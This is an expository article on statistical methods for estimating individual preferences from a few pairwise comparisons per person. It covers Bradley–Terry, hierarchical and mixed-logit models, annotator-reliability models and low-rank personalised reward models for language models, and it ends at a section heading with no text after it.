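# Estimating individual preferences when each person gives only a few comparisons

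## The problem: one person's utilities from a few comparisons

Preference estimation infers how much people value options from the choices they make between them. The data are often comparisons, in each of which one person says which of two options they prefer. A statistical model uses these answers to estimate a number for each option, called its utility. The higher an option's utility, the more likely it is to be chosen. Psychometricians, sports statisticians and voting researchers have long used this method, and developers of large language models now use it too. They ask people to compare responses, fit a reward model that predicts the utility people attach to a response, and then adjust the language model towards responses with high predicted utility.

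Most of these models estimate one set of utilities for everybody. Others try to estimate a separate utility function for each person, for instance so that a chatbot can suit whoever is using it. But comparing two options takes time, so each person provides little data. *PerSPL* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, points out that even the people in the training data leave only short histories, and a new user leaves a handful of answers. The methods therefore also use other people's comparisons. The resulting estimate mixes the person's own taste, the average taste of everybody else and chance variation in a few answers, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

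### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. For one person and two options A and B, with utilities u(A) and u(B), it gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

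The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two utilities. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The same formula follows if a person adds new random noise to each utility every time they choose and picks the option with the higher total. The noise must come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve. Under the model, people therefore contradict themselves sometimes, and more often when the options are close in utility.

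The formula depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Utilities of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 102 and 100, or −5 and −7, so comparisons determine utilities only up to an added constant. Analysts fix this constant by convention, either by setting one option's utility to zero or by making all the utilities sum to zero. The choice doesn't affect predictions, but we can't tell from comparisons alone whether a person likes both options or dislikes both.

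When there are many people, each person i has their own utility function, rᵢ. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) models the probability that person i prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given a prompt x, as the logistic function of rᵢ(x, y₁) − rᵢ(x, y₂). Because rᵢ takes text as input, an estimate of it can also score responses that nobody has compared.

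### What two answers leave open

Suppose a person chooses A over B, then B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, several utility functions give these two answers the following probabilities.

| u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Probability of both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 53% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 7% |

The third and fourth rows fit equally well, so the answers don't show whether B is closer to A or to C. Even if the person's real order is the reverse, as in the last row, they would still choose against it twice and give these answers about once in fourteen tries.

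The fit also keeps improving as the gaps widen. Maximum likelihood, which picks the utilities that make the observed answers most probable, therefore has no finite solution here. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite solution exists exactly when, however the options are split into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. An option that has won all its comparisons violates this condition, as Fang and colleagues note, and such an option is hard to avoid with only a few answers per person.

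A single mistaken answer can change the estimate from an infinitely strong preference to none. If the person now compares A with C and chooses A, the estimates still go to infinity. If they choose C, the three answers form a cycle, and maximum likelihood gives all three options the same utility.

The usual remedy is a prior or a penalty that favours small utilities. It makes the estimate finite, but with so little data the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's choice of prior. With a normal prior of variance 1 on each utility, the most probable utilities after the original two answers imply a 60% chance that the person would choose A over B again. With a variance of 10, the chance is 84%.

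The problem is harder with language-model responses, because hardly any response appears twice and utility has to be estimated as a function of the text. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) represents each response by 4,096 numbers, which are an existing reward model's activations on the text. A person's utility function is a direction in that space. When a person has given fewer than 4,096 comparisons, there are almost always infinitely many directions that reproduce all of their answers, including any mistakes.

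### Three ways to fit many people

Suppose ten people each say once whether they prefer a formal response, A, or a casual one, B. Nine choose A and the tenth chooses B. The tenth person may like casual writing, or may have clicked without reading.

The simplest approach is to pool the answers and fit one model for everyone. The pooled utility gap is the natural logarithm of nine, about 2.2, and the model predicts that each person will choose A with 90% probability. If the tenth person chose B carelessly, that prediction is good for them too, and their mistake has little effect on the model. If they truly prefer B, the model will be wrong about them on nearly every question of this kind, and more answers from the other nine will not help. Pooling works even less well when people split evenly between two preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference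 Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses the same formal and casual pair to show that a pooled model then gives both responses about the same utility, which matches neither group's preferences.

Fitting a separate model for each person removes the averaging. In the example, every model becomes certain of its person's preference, A for nine people and B for the tenth. Someone who really prefers casual writing gets a correct model at once, but someone who clicked carelessly gets a model of their mistake, with nobody else's answers to correct it. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls separate models optimal in theory if each person has supplied enough data, and Shenfeld and colleagues say this usually takes thousands of data points. Dong and colleagues found separate models a strong baseline in practice, but one of their datasets had 179,000 samples from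 just five annotators.

The third course is a shared model with shrunken personal terms. It splits each person's utility function in two:

utility for person i = population term + personal term for person i

Everyone in the model shares the population term, and the personal term is that person's estimated deviation from it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends many more shared parameters than personal ones, so that the model can adapt to a new person quickly. The fitting procedure also penalises large personal terms. This pulls estimates towards the population term, an effect called shrinkage, which is stronger the less data the person has given. After one choice of B, the tenth person's predicted probability of choosing A falls from 90% only part of the way to zero. This keeps the error small if the choice was a slip, but if it was sincere, the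 model at first predicts more conventional preferences than the person has, and correcting that takes more answers from them.

How far a personal term should move after a few answers depends on how much people really differ, which the analyst has to estimate from the same sparse data. Too much shrinkage hides real disagreement. It is also easy to shrink too little and mistake noise for preference. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal terms for new people from five pairs each, using those terms made predictions of the people's other answers about 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the population term alone.

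### Stable disagreement and response noise

The best approach depends on why people's answers differ. One reason is stable disagreement, meaning differences between people that persist when they answer again. Another is response noise, meaning variation in one person's answers to the same comparison due to inattention, a passing mood or near-indifference between the options.

One answer per person cannot separate differences between people from inconsistency within each person. For example, nine people out of ten in one population might always choose A while the tenth always chooses B. In a second population, everyone might choose A nine times out of ten. A survey that asks the question once finds 90% for A in both populations. If it asks twice, repeat agreement, the share of people who give the same answer both times, is 100% in the first population and 82% in the second.

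Personal models can help only in the first population. A pooled model predicts 90% of answers correctly in both populations. A perfect personal model would predict every answer in the first, but no model can do better than 90% in the second. Dong and colleagues likewise describe the room for personalisation as the gap between one shared model's accuracy and the consistency of individuals. They had no repeated answers from which to measure that consistency, and could only suggest that it probably does not exceed 0.9.

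### PRISM and Community Alignment

Much of the evidence on personalised reward models comes from two public datasets that keep each person's answers apart.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, of whom 1,396 went on to the conversations | 3,603 |
| Where | 75 countries; 1% of the data not in English | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India; 66% of the data not in English |
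| Task | Rate each response on a slider | Choose one response out of four |
| Prompts | Participants' own | Partly the researchers', partly the annotators' own |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median judged turns per person | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited paid participants online in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly match the census. They asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on a topic that reflected the participant's values and two on a controversial topic. In the opening turn, up to four of 21 language models responded, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which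 the participant did not see. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses at each later turn.

An analyst can turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing the responses within a turn and counting the higher score as the winner. This discards strength of preference, since a response scored 90 beats one scored 10 just as it beats one scored 75. Very small gaps may mean nothing, so Kirk and colleagues recommend treating differences below a threshold of 5 to 10 points as ties. They based this threshold on 44 cases in which a participant received identical responses and rated each of them. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, compared with 35.4 points when different participants rated the same response. This contrast is encouraging but weak evidence that disagreements between people are stable. Nearly all the identical responses appeared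 in the same turn, so the 5.8-point difference reflects imprecise use of the slider more than consistency from day to day, and many of the responses that several people rated were replies to greetings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants and found that their ratings and explicit rankings in the same trial agreed on the best of four models only 68.8% of the time.

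*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset to address a different weakness. Ordinary language models tend to produce similar responses, and people cannot reveal a disagreement about options they never see. When the researchers drew four responses from one model, between 60% and 80% of the sets contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. They therefore instructed a model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. Paid annotators then chose their favourite.

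The medians in the table count turns, and one turn can yield several comparisons. Choosing one response from four yields three comparisons, the winner against each loser, but leaves the order of the losers unknown. Rating four responses yields up to six comparisons. These six give less information than six separate answers, because scores cannot form a cycle and one careless rating affects three pairs. Eldagla and colleagues kept English-language data from Community Alignment annotators with at least 50 usable pairs. Their median was 225 pairs per person, and roughly a tenth of that in PRISM.

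Zhang and colleagues also report a separate survey of 15,000 people, each of whom chose responses to 20 everyday prompts. Average scores on two value dimensions, such as traditional versus secular, varied widely within every country. Response noise alone would produce some of that spread. About 70% of the prompts concerned the two dimensions, so if they were split evenly, each of a person's two scores averages about seven choices. If everybody had picked at random among a traditional response (0), a balanced one (0.5) and a secular one (1), averages of seven choices would have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

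### Other things that look like disagreement

People with the same tastes can also give different answers because they judged different items. PRISM participants rarely judged the same ones, and Kirk and colleagues found only 40 combinations of prompt and response that two or more participants had rated. Rankings also depended on the topic, with zephyr-7b ranking high in conversations about controversial subjects and low in unguided ones, and claude-2 doing the opposite. A participant who mostly argues about politics could therefore seem to have a personal liking for Zephyr's style. Community Alignment allows a cleaner test of whether tastes differ, because ten or more annotators share some of its prompts.

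Different interpretations of the question are harder to detect. PRISM deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a response good. One participant may judge whether a response is true and another whether it is pleasant to read. Both may answer consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference. Slider scores raise a similar problem. If one person scores everything high and another scores everything low, the second may use the scale more harshly or may have received worse responses, and Kirk and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. Turning the scores into comparisons removes this difference in level, even if it reflects a real difference in quality.

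People also differ in consistency. Suppose a careful person has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for three options, and a hurried person ranks the options the same way but answers as if their utilities were 1, 0.5 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the careful person chooses the best option over the second-best 88% of the time, and the hurried person does so 62% of the time. The formula has no separate parameter for carelessness, so a model with personal terms fits the hurried person as having weaker preferences, even if the two would agree on every comparison they both took time over.

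## Random-effects and hierarchical choice models

Random-effects models, also called hierarchical models, treat each person's tastes as a random draw from a population distribution. They estimate the width of that distribution from everyone's comparisons, and the narrower it is, the more they shrink each person's estimate toward the population average. Economists, psychometricians and market researchers use them for surveys in which each respondent makes only a few choices.

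Train (2009), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, gives the example of anglers choosing between fishing sites. Some like a site with a campground because they can stay overnight, and others dislike the noise and crowds. The fitted normal distribution for the utility that a campground adds has a mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655, so an estimated 53% of anglers like campgrounds and 47% dislike them.

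We need a particular angler's choices to estimate their preferences, and the fitted distribution lets us learn something from even one choice. Suppose an angler picks a site with a campground over an otherwise identical site without one. Under the fitted distribution, the probability that this angler likes campgrounds rises from 53% to about 77%. Three such choices in a row raise it to about 94%.

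### From the population to one person

In the first of the calculation's three steps, the analyst assumes a shape for the population distribution, usually a normal one. β stands for one person's tastes (here, the utility that a campground adds for them), and θ stands for the parameters of the distribution (here, its mean and standard deviation). The distribution has a density g(β | θ), which is high for common tastes and low for rare ones.

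The second step fits θ to everyone's answers. If we knew a person's β, the choice model would give us the probability of each of their answers, and multiplying these would give the probability of their whole set of answers, y. Since we don't know β, we average over the population:

P(y | θ) = ∫ P(y | β) g(β | θ) dβ

The analyst looks for the θ that makes the product of these probabilities over all people as large as possible.

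The third step applies Bayes' rule to one person:

h(β | y, θ) = P(y | β) g(β | θ) / P(y | θ)

The distribution of a person's tastes given their answers is the population distribution reweighted towards tastes that make those answers likely. Its mean is the usual estimate of the person's tastes, and their personal term is that mean minus the population mean.

Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, use the same distribution to predict a new answer. The predicted probability is the probability of the old answers and the new one together, divided by the probability of the old answers alone. Suppose the utility gap between formal and casual writing has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across people, and someone chooses the formal response five times out of five. The population term alone gives a 50% chance that they will choose it again. A model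 fitted only to this person gives 100%, and the hierarchical model gives 75%.

Answers from the same person resemble each other, which lets the second step measure how much tastes vary. Suppose everyone in this population answers two comparisons between formal and casual writing. If tastes didn't vary, half of the people would choose the same style both times. If tastes had a standard deviation of 1, 59% would. In a sample of 1,000 people, chance typically moves this share by less than 2 percentage points, so two answers each are enough to detect the variation, although they give little information about any one person. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the share is only 53%, and detection is much less certain. Anything else that makes one person's answers alike, such as a mood that lasts the whole session, inflates the estimate of how much tastes vary.

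### Personal terms for options and for features

Böckenholt (2001), in *Hierarchical modeling of paired comparison data*, added random effects to the Bradley–Terry model and showed that standard multilevel software can fit the result. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews this and related models. In Böckenholt's version, the utility of option i for person s is

uₛ(i) = μᵢ + βᵢ · xₛ + Uₛᵢ

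and the probability that the person prefers i to j is the logistic function of uₛ(i) − uₛ(j). Here μᵢ is the option's average utility, xₛ lists characteristics of the person, such as the languages they speak, and βᵢ contains the effect of each characteristic on the utility of option i. The personal term Uₛᵢ covers whatever is left. The model assumes that a person's terms for all the options come from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero.

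That distribution can include correlations between options, so that an answer about one option also changes the estimate for another. Cattelan uses a model with normal instead of logistic noise to analyse a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities as places to study abroad. The estimated correlation between tastes for Barcelona and Milan is 0.72, so a student who chooses Barcelona over its rivals gets a higher estimate for Milan too. The correlations depend partly on convention, because comparisons reveal only differences in utility. Cattelan gives two sets of correlations that fit the data equally well, one with −0.50 between Paris and St. Gallen and the other with −0.69.

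Mattos and Ramos (2021), in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package*, use a simpler version in which the personal terms are independent and share one standard deviation. They reanalysed a study of 153 people who compared five ways of making medical decisions, from deciding alone to leaving everything to the doctor. Each person answered ten comparisons, as many as there are pairs of options. Mattos and Ramos compared models by WAIC, which estimates from the fitted data how well a model would predict new answers; lower is better. The plain Bradley–Terry model scored 1422.6, and a model with personal terms and four questionnaire scores about each person scored 801.8.

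The personal terms had a large estimated standard deviation of 3.60. On average, the utility of sharing the decision with the doctor was 2.8 higher than that of making the final decision oneself after hearing the doctor's opinion. Someone with average tastes would therefore choose to share the decision 94% of the time. But the difference between two personal terms has a standard deviation of 5.1, so the fitted distribution implies that 29% of people would rather make the final decision themselves. These people answered consistently across different pairs, but the analysis doesn't include answers to the same questions at a later date, so it can't show how long their preferences last.

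Mixed logit, the version common in economics, attaches personal terms to features instead of options. Each option i has a list of measured features xᵢ, such as a price and a contract length, and each person n has a list of coefficients βₙ, one per feature:

P(person n chooses i) = exp(βₙ · xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βₙ · xⱼ)

The sum is over all the options offered. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, with βₙ · xᵢ as the utility of option i. The coefficients have a population mean b and a covariance matrix W, which describes how much each taste varies across people and which tastes are correlated. The utility is therefore the sum of a population term, b · xᵢ, and a personal term, (βₙ − b) · xᵢ.

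Böckenholt's personal terms apply only to options in the survey. Mixed logit can predict a person's utility for an option that nobody has compared, if the analyst has measured the features people care about. It is therefore better suited to language-model responses, which hardly ever appear twice.

### Simulated likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo

The integral in the second step usually has no exact formula, so Revelt and Train approximate it by simulation. The computer draws many values of β from the population distribution, calculates the probability of a person's answers under each, and averages these probabilities. It does this for everyone, adjusts θ to make the answers more probable, and repeats until no adjustment helps. To estimate one person's tastes, it then averages the draws, weighting each by the probability of that person's answers under it.

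The Bayesian alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, also puts a prior on b and W, and draws these and everyone's tastes in turn. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, describe a common version called Gibbs sampling. With N people, each round goes as follows:

- Draw the population mean b from a normal distribution centred on the average of everyone's current βₙ, with covariance W/N.
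- Draw W from an inverted Wishart distribution, a standard distribution for covariance matrices, given b and everyone's current βₙ.
- For each person, propose a new βₙ and accept or reject it according to how well it fits both their answers and the population distribution.

After many rounds, the average of a person's draws is the estimate of their tastes. This method avoids calculating the averaged choice probabilities used in simulated likelihood (Train 2012, *Bayesian Procedures*). Mattos and Ramos instead use the No-U-Turn sampler, a newer algorithm that updates all the parameters together and is more efficient for hierarchical models.

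Simulated likelihood and Gibbs sampling give similar estimates. Huber and Train applied both to the same consumer survey, and the two sets of personal estimates had a correlation of at least 0.975 for every feature. Convenience is therefore a bigger factor in choosing between them. With simulated likelihood, the analyst can change the assumed shape of the population by editing one line of code, whereas Gibbs sampling works better with many features. The matrix W contains K(K+1)/2 separate numbers for K features, which is 21 for six features but about 8.4 million for the 4,096 activations that Eldagla and colleagues use to represent a response. No realistic number of annotators could provide enough data to estimate that many correlations without further restrictions.

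### How much a few answers recover

A short formula gives a rough idea of how well these models can estimate one person. Consider a single taste β that has mean m and standard deviation τ in the population. Fitting a person's answers alone gives an estimate β̂ with an error variance of roughly 1/I. Here I is the Fisher information in the answers, which measures how sharply their probability falls as β moves away from its best-fitting value. If both the population and the error are roughly normal, Bayes' rule weights the person's own estimate and the population mean by their precision, the inverse of the variance:

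estimate = m + R(β̂ − m), where R = I / (I + 1/τ²) = τ²I / (1 + τ²I)

R is also the share of the personal variance τ² that the shrunken estimates recover. Across people, β̂ has variance τ² + 1/I, where τ² comes from real differences and 1/I from error. Shrinkage multiplies deviations by R, which multiplies their variance by R², and R²(τ² + 1/I) = Rτ².

The information depends on the comparisons. If the two options differ by x on the relevant feature and the person chooses the first with probability p, the comparison adds p(1 − p)x² to I. This is largest when the choice is even. For near-even choices and a contrast of 1, each comparison contributes about a quarter, so n comparisons give I ≈ n/4 and

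R ≈ n / (n + 4/τ²)

The population mean therefore carries as much weight as 4/τ² of the person's own comparisons, which is 4 comparisons if τ = 1 and 16 if τ = 0.5. If people are indifferent on average, someone one standard deviation above the mean chooses the option with the feature 73% of the time when τ = 1 and 62% when τ = 0.5.

| Share of personal variance recovered | 5 comparisons | 15 comparisons | 50 comparisons |
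|---|---|---|---|
| One taste, τ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| One taste, τ = 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Ten independent tastes, τ = 1 for each | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The last row spreads the comparisons evenly over ten independent directions, so 15 comparisons give only 1.5 per direction. The median PRISM participant judged 19 turns, which is enough to estimate one strong taste fairly well, but not ten.

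The figures are approximate and tend to be optimistic. They assume near-even choices, which provide information of 0.25 per comparison, but someone with a strong taste (β = 2) provides only 0.10. Many pairs also differ by less than 1 on the feature, and halving the difference cuts the information to a quarter. The formula treats m and τ as known, although the analyst has to estimate them. It also assumes that comparisons are independent, which isn't true of the six that come from rating four responses.

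### Why the estimates vary less than people do

The estimates have variance Rτ², so they cluster more tightly around the population mean than people's true preferences do. With τ = 1 and five comparisons per person, their standard deviation is about 0.75. The remaining variance, (1 − R)τ², is the uncertainty about each person. A histogram of the estimates therefore makes people look more alike than they are, especially when they have answered few comparisons. The fitted τ is a better measure of how much a population disagrees. However, stretching the estimates to match the true spread would increase the average error in predicting individuals.

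The spread of the estimates is also a poor measure of how much the model has learned. Revelt and Train point out that chance answers move some estimates away from a person's true tastes, and these errors add to the spread too. In the same example, the estimates have 75% of the true standard deviation, but the typical error is only a third smaller than if everyone were given the population mean. About 23% of people get an estimate on the wrong side of the mean, and about a third do when τ = 0.5.

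### Minorities and the shape of the population

These results assume that tastes follow the model's distribution. Huber and Train explain that Bayesian analysts assume normally distributed tastes because this makes sampling easy, which is not evidence that tastes are distributed that way. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits badly when a small group wants something quite different from everyone else.

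Suppose 90% of a population prefer formal writing by a utility gap of 1, and the rest prefer casual writing by a gap of 2. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a mean of 0.7 in favour of formal writing and a standard deviation of 0.9. The minority lies three standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution has almost nobody. Suppose a member of the minority chooses the casual response in all five of their comparisons. The normal model gives a 65% chance that they will choose the casual response in the next one. A model with the correct two groups gives 87%, close to the true value of 88%. The normal model also shrinks estimates for the majority towards the mean, but by much less because they are already near it.

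More answers from the person gradually correct this error, because a normal distribution gives every value of β some probability. Revelt and Train also fit uniform and triangular distributions, which end at a fixed distance from the mean. These exclude implausibly extreme tastes, but a person's estimate can never move beyond the edge, however many answers they give. If tastes are in fact continuous, a two-group distribution misrepresents someone in the middle as an uncertain member of one group or the other.

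Revelt and Train suggest checking the model by averaging everyone's conditional distributions, h. If the model is right, the average should reproduce the fitted population distribution. A mismatch may mean that the assumed shape of the population distribution is wrong, but it can also result from a small sample, too few simulation draws or a fit that stopped at a local maximum. The check is weak when people have answered only a few comparisons, because each conditional distribution then still looks much like the assumed one. *Individual-specific posterior distributions from Mixed Logit models* (2020) tests such checks by simulation and warns of risks in relying on individual estimates.

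### Shrinking towards similar people

Covariates, such as a person's language or country, change the point towards which that person's estimate shrinks. A covariate matters only if it affects some options more than others. In the Vienna survey, students who knew Italian well gave Milan a higher utility, and those who knew French did the same for Paris. Cattelan uses such effects to predict that a management student with good English and French has a 46% chance of preferring London to Paris, a 41% chance of preferring Paris and a 13% chance of having no preference. If the same student specialised in another subject, the chance of preferring London would rise to 55% and the chance of preferring Paris would fall to 33%. These predictions require no comparisons from the student.

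Adding country to a model of the Community Alignment data would likewise shrink an Indian annotator's estimate towards the Indian average instead of the average for all five countries. This helps most for people who have answered few comparisons. If τ = 1 and country accounts for a fifth of the variance in a taste, the model recovers 20% of the variance before any answers, instead of none, and 60% after five comparisons, instead of 56%. However, estimates may get worse for people who are unusual for their country. Their estimates can start further from their real tastes, and shrink more strongly because tastes vary less within a country than across the whole population. In this example, the weight on a person's own five answers falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

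Known characteristics may explain only a small part of why people differ. In the study of medical decisions, the questionnaire measured how far people believed their health depended on themselves, chance, doctors or other people. When Mattos and Ramos added these four scores to the plain model, WAIC fell from 1422.6 to 1378.7. It fell much further, to 801.8, when they added personal terms. The 95% intervals for all twenty estimated effects of the scores included zero.

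### Models in which people differ only in reliability

Some models have a parameter for each person but no personal tastes. They assume that the options have one true ranking and estimate how reliably each person reports it. An influential example is Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*. It gives annotator k a parameter ηₖ, the probability that they agree with the true preference:

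P(k chooses A over B) = ηₖ P(A beats B) + (1 − ηₖ) P(B beats A)

Here P(A beats B) comes from a Bradley–Terry model that all annotators share. An annotator with η = 1 follows that model. An annotator with η = 0.5 chooses either option with probability 50% whatever the utilities are, so their answers have no influence on the ranking. Chen and colleagues call such annotators spammers. An annotator with η near 0 consistently answers the opposite way, which they attribute to malice or poor information, and Crowd-BT reverses that annotator's answers. If most people prefer formal writing and one annotator sincerely and consistently prefers casual writing, Crowd-BT counts each of that annotator's choices as a vote for formal writing.

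We can't tell from the answers which side is right, because reversing the whole ranking and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the probability of the data unchanged. Chen and colleagues resolve this by assuming that most annotators are good and starting the fit with η = 1 for everyone. This is reasonable for one of the tasks they have in mind, judging which of two texts is harder to read, because someone who consistently disagrees has probably misunderstood the instructions. It is much less reasonable when people are asked which response they like.

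A Bayesian successor called BBQ treats dissenters differently. In Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, rater r follows the shared Bradley–Terry model with probability qᵣ and otherwise flips a coin:

P(r chooses A over B) = qᵣ P(A beats B) + (1 − qᵣ)/2

Since q can't be negative, the model cannot represent a rater who reliably prefers what the majority rejects. It can only set q close to zero and ignore their answers. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each answer is to be informed and using those probabilities as weights to update the ranking and the raters' quality. Suppose a rater has q = 0.8 and the shared model gives A a 90% chance of beating B. The rater's answer gets a weight of 0.88 if they choose A and 0.44 if they choose B, so the unpopular answer counts half as much as the popular one would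 have from the same person.

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on several datasets, including judgments of compressed images from raters who had not passed checks of their eyesight and screens. They repeatedly resampled these raters and measured how often each method picked the same best system as an official leaderboard. BBQ did so 61% of the time, Crowd-BT 32% and a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model without rater quality 24%. This is good evidence that BBQ helps when the goal is a shared ranking, but not that raters with low scores were careless. Raters' estimated quality rose with their agreement with the final ranking (correlations were 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones), as we would expect from the formula whether people disagreed out of carelessness or taste. Some unscreened raters agreed with the ranking less than half the time. Poor eyesight or a bad screen may explain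 some of this, but those raters may also have been bothered by different flaws in the images.

A third type of model multiplies the shared utility gap by a personal precision, γ. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several such models with Crowd-BT. An annotator with γ near zero answers almost at random and has little influence compared with one whose γ is large. A larger γ makes a person's choices more predictable, which is easy to confuse with stronger tastes, but no positive γ changes which option they prefer.

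The word "hierarchical" in a model's name doesn't settle whether it allows for different tastes. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, asked eight mental-health clinicians to rate possible answers to ambiguous questions, such as whether to admit a patient against their will. They wanted to preserve disagreement and regarded most differences between the experts as legitimate. Yet their hierarchical Bradley–Terry model gives each clinician only an offset and a slope:

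P(a prefers i to j) = logistic(γₐ + αₐ(βᵢ − βⱼ))

In this formula, βᵢ and βⱼ are the answers' utilities, which all clinicians share. Clinician a's slope, αₐ, can capture how sharply they separate the answers, and the offset, γₐ, can capture how strict they are. Because the utilities are shared, the model cannot represent one clinician who favours admission in one case and discharge in another while a colleague consistently favours the reverse.

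## Annotator embeddings and low-rank reward models

Mixed logit can score a new response only if the analyst has listed and measured the features that people care about, and nobody has such a list for text. Machine-learning researchers therefore let a neural network learn the features from everyone's comparisons and add a few parameters for each person. Their designs differ mainly in how many parameters they give each person.

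### A separate output layer for each annotator

The design with the most parameters per person comes from research on subjective labels, such as whether a post is hateful. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, used the language model BERT to turn each text into 768 numbers. Each annotator has their own output layer, or head, which turns these numbers into a probability for that annotator's label. Each label trains its annotator's head and the BERT network that all the heads share.

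One annotator's labels improve predictions for another only through this network. Even if two annotators agree about everything, each head has to learn their shared view from its own annotator's labels. This worked in the study because its two datasets had 18 and 82 annotators, and the 18 had labelled 4,807 posts each on average. Five answers from one person are too few to determine a head's 768 weights.

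One remedy is to use fewer heads. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree and trains one model per group. It reports that this predicts better than training one model per annotator. However, everyone in a group gets the same estimate, even someone who differs greatly from the rest of the group.

### One learned vector per annotator

An annotator embedding is a vector that represents one person and is given to the network along with the text. In *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), each annotator has a vector as long as the network's internal representation of a word. The model multiplies this vector by a number that depends on both the text and the annotator, then adds the result to the first position of the input. The same vector can therefore have a large effect on the model's output for a text about religion and almost none for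 one about cooking.

Heads give each annotator separate weights for interpreting the text, whereas embeddings give each annotator a vector that the layers above the input learn to interpret using everyone's labels. If many annotators dislike sarcasm, the network can learn once how to recognise it, and a new annotator's vector only has to indicate that they belong to this group. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) say that embeddings therefore scale to thousands of annotators with few labels each, while heads do not. The datasets that Deng and colleagues used include one with 1,481 annotators and an average of 41 labels each, and another with 496 annotators and an average of 24.

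Deng and colleagues tried a second vector, built from a person's labels. The model learns one vector for each possible label and averages the vectors of the labels that the annotator gave to other texts. With two labels, this average depends only on how often the annotator used each one. It can help identify someone who calls nearly everything hateful, but it provides almost no information about taste in comparisons if the options appear in random order, because "first" and "second" are then arbitrary labels. In the study's humour dataset, where people said which of two texts was funnier or declared a tie, the average could mainly capture how often someone declared ties.

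### The low-rank reward model

A low-rank reward model leaves each person only a handful of numbers. Person u's utility for response y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

The embedding e(x, y) is a list of d numbers that represents the prompt and response together. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes it from the layer just below the output of an existing reward model, where d is 4,096. That model stays frozen, or unchanged, so each response's embedding needs to be calculated only once.

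V is a matrix with d rows and K columns, shared by everyone. Taking the dot product of a response's embedding with one column gives a score for that response, so each column acts as a small reward model, called a basis function. The vector w_u contains person u's K weights, one for each basis function, and these weights are the only parameters specific to that person.

Suppose one of two basis functions scores formality and the other scores brevity. (In practice, a basis function may not correspond to a trait we can name.) Response A is formal and long, with scores of 2 and −1. Response B is casual and short, with scores of 0 and 1. A person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has a utility of 1.7 for A and 0.1 for B, and chooses A with 83% probability. A person with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has a utility of −0.1 for A and 0.7 for B, and chooses A with 31% probability.

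The idea comes from recommender systems. Suppose a table has a row for each person, a column for each film, and each person's utility for each film in the cells. If tastes vary in only a few ways, the table is the product of two thin tables, one describing people and the other describing films. K is the rank of the full table. A table with a column for every possible response would be too large to build, so Bose and colleagues compute each response's description from its text.

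The low-rank model is also close to mixed logit. The K scores serve as the features and w_u as a person's coefficients, but the model learns the features from the data instead of using measured ones. With eight features, a full covariance matrix of tastes has 36 distinct entries, compared with 8.4 million for the raw embedding.

The model can't express any taste outside the K columns. If nobody in the training data cared about bullet points, the basis may contain no function that responds to them. A new person who hates bullet points then gets a poor estimate, however many comparisons they answer. The frozen embedding adds another limit because it comes from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and that training may have discarded details on which people differ.

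### Training the basis and fitting a new person

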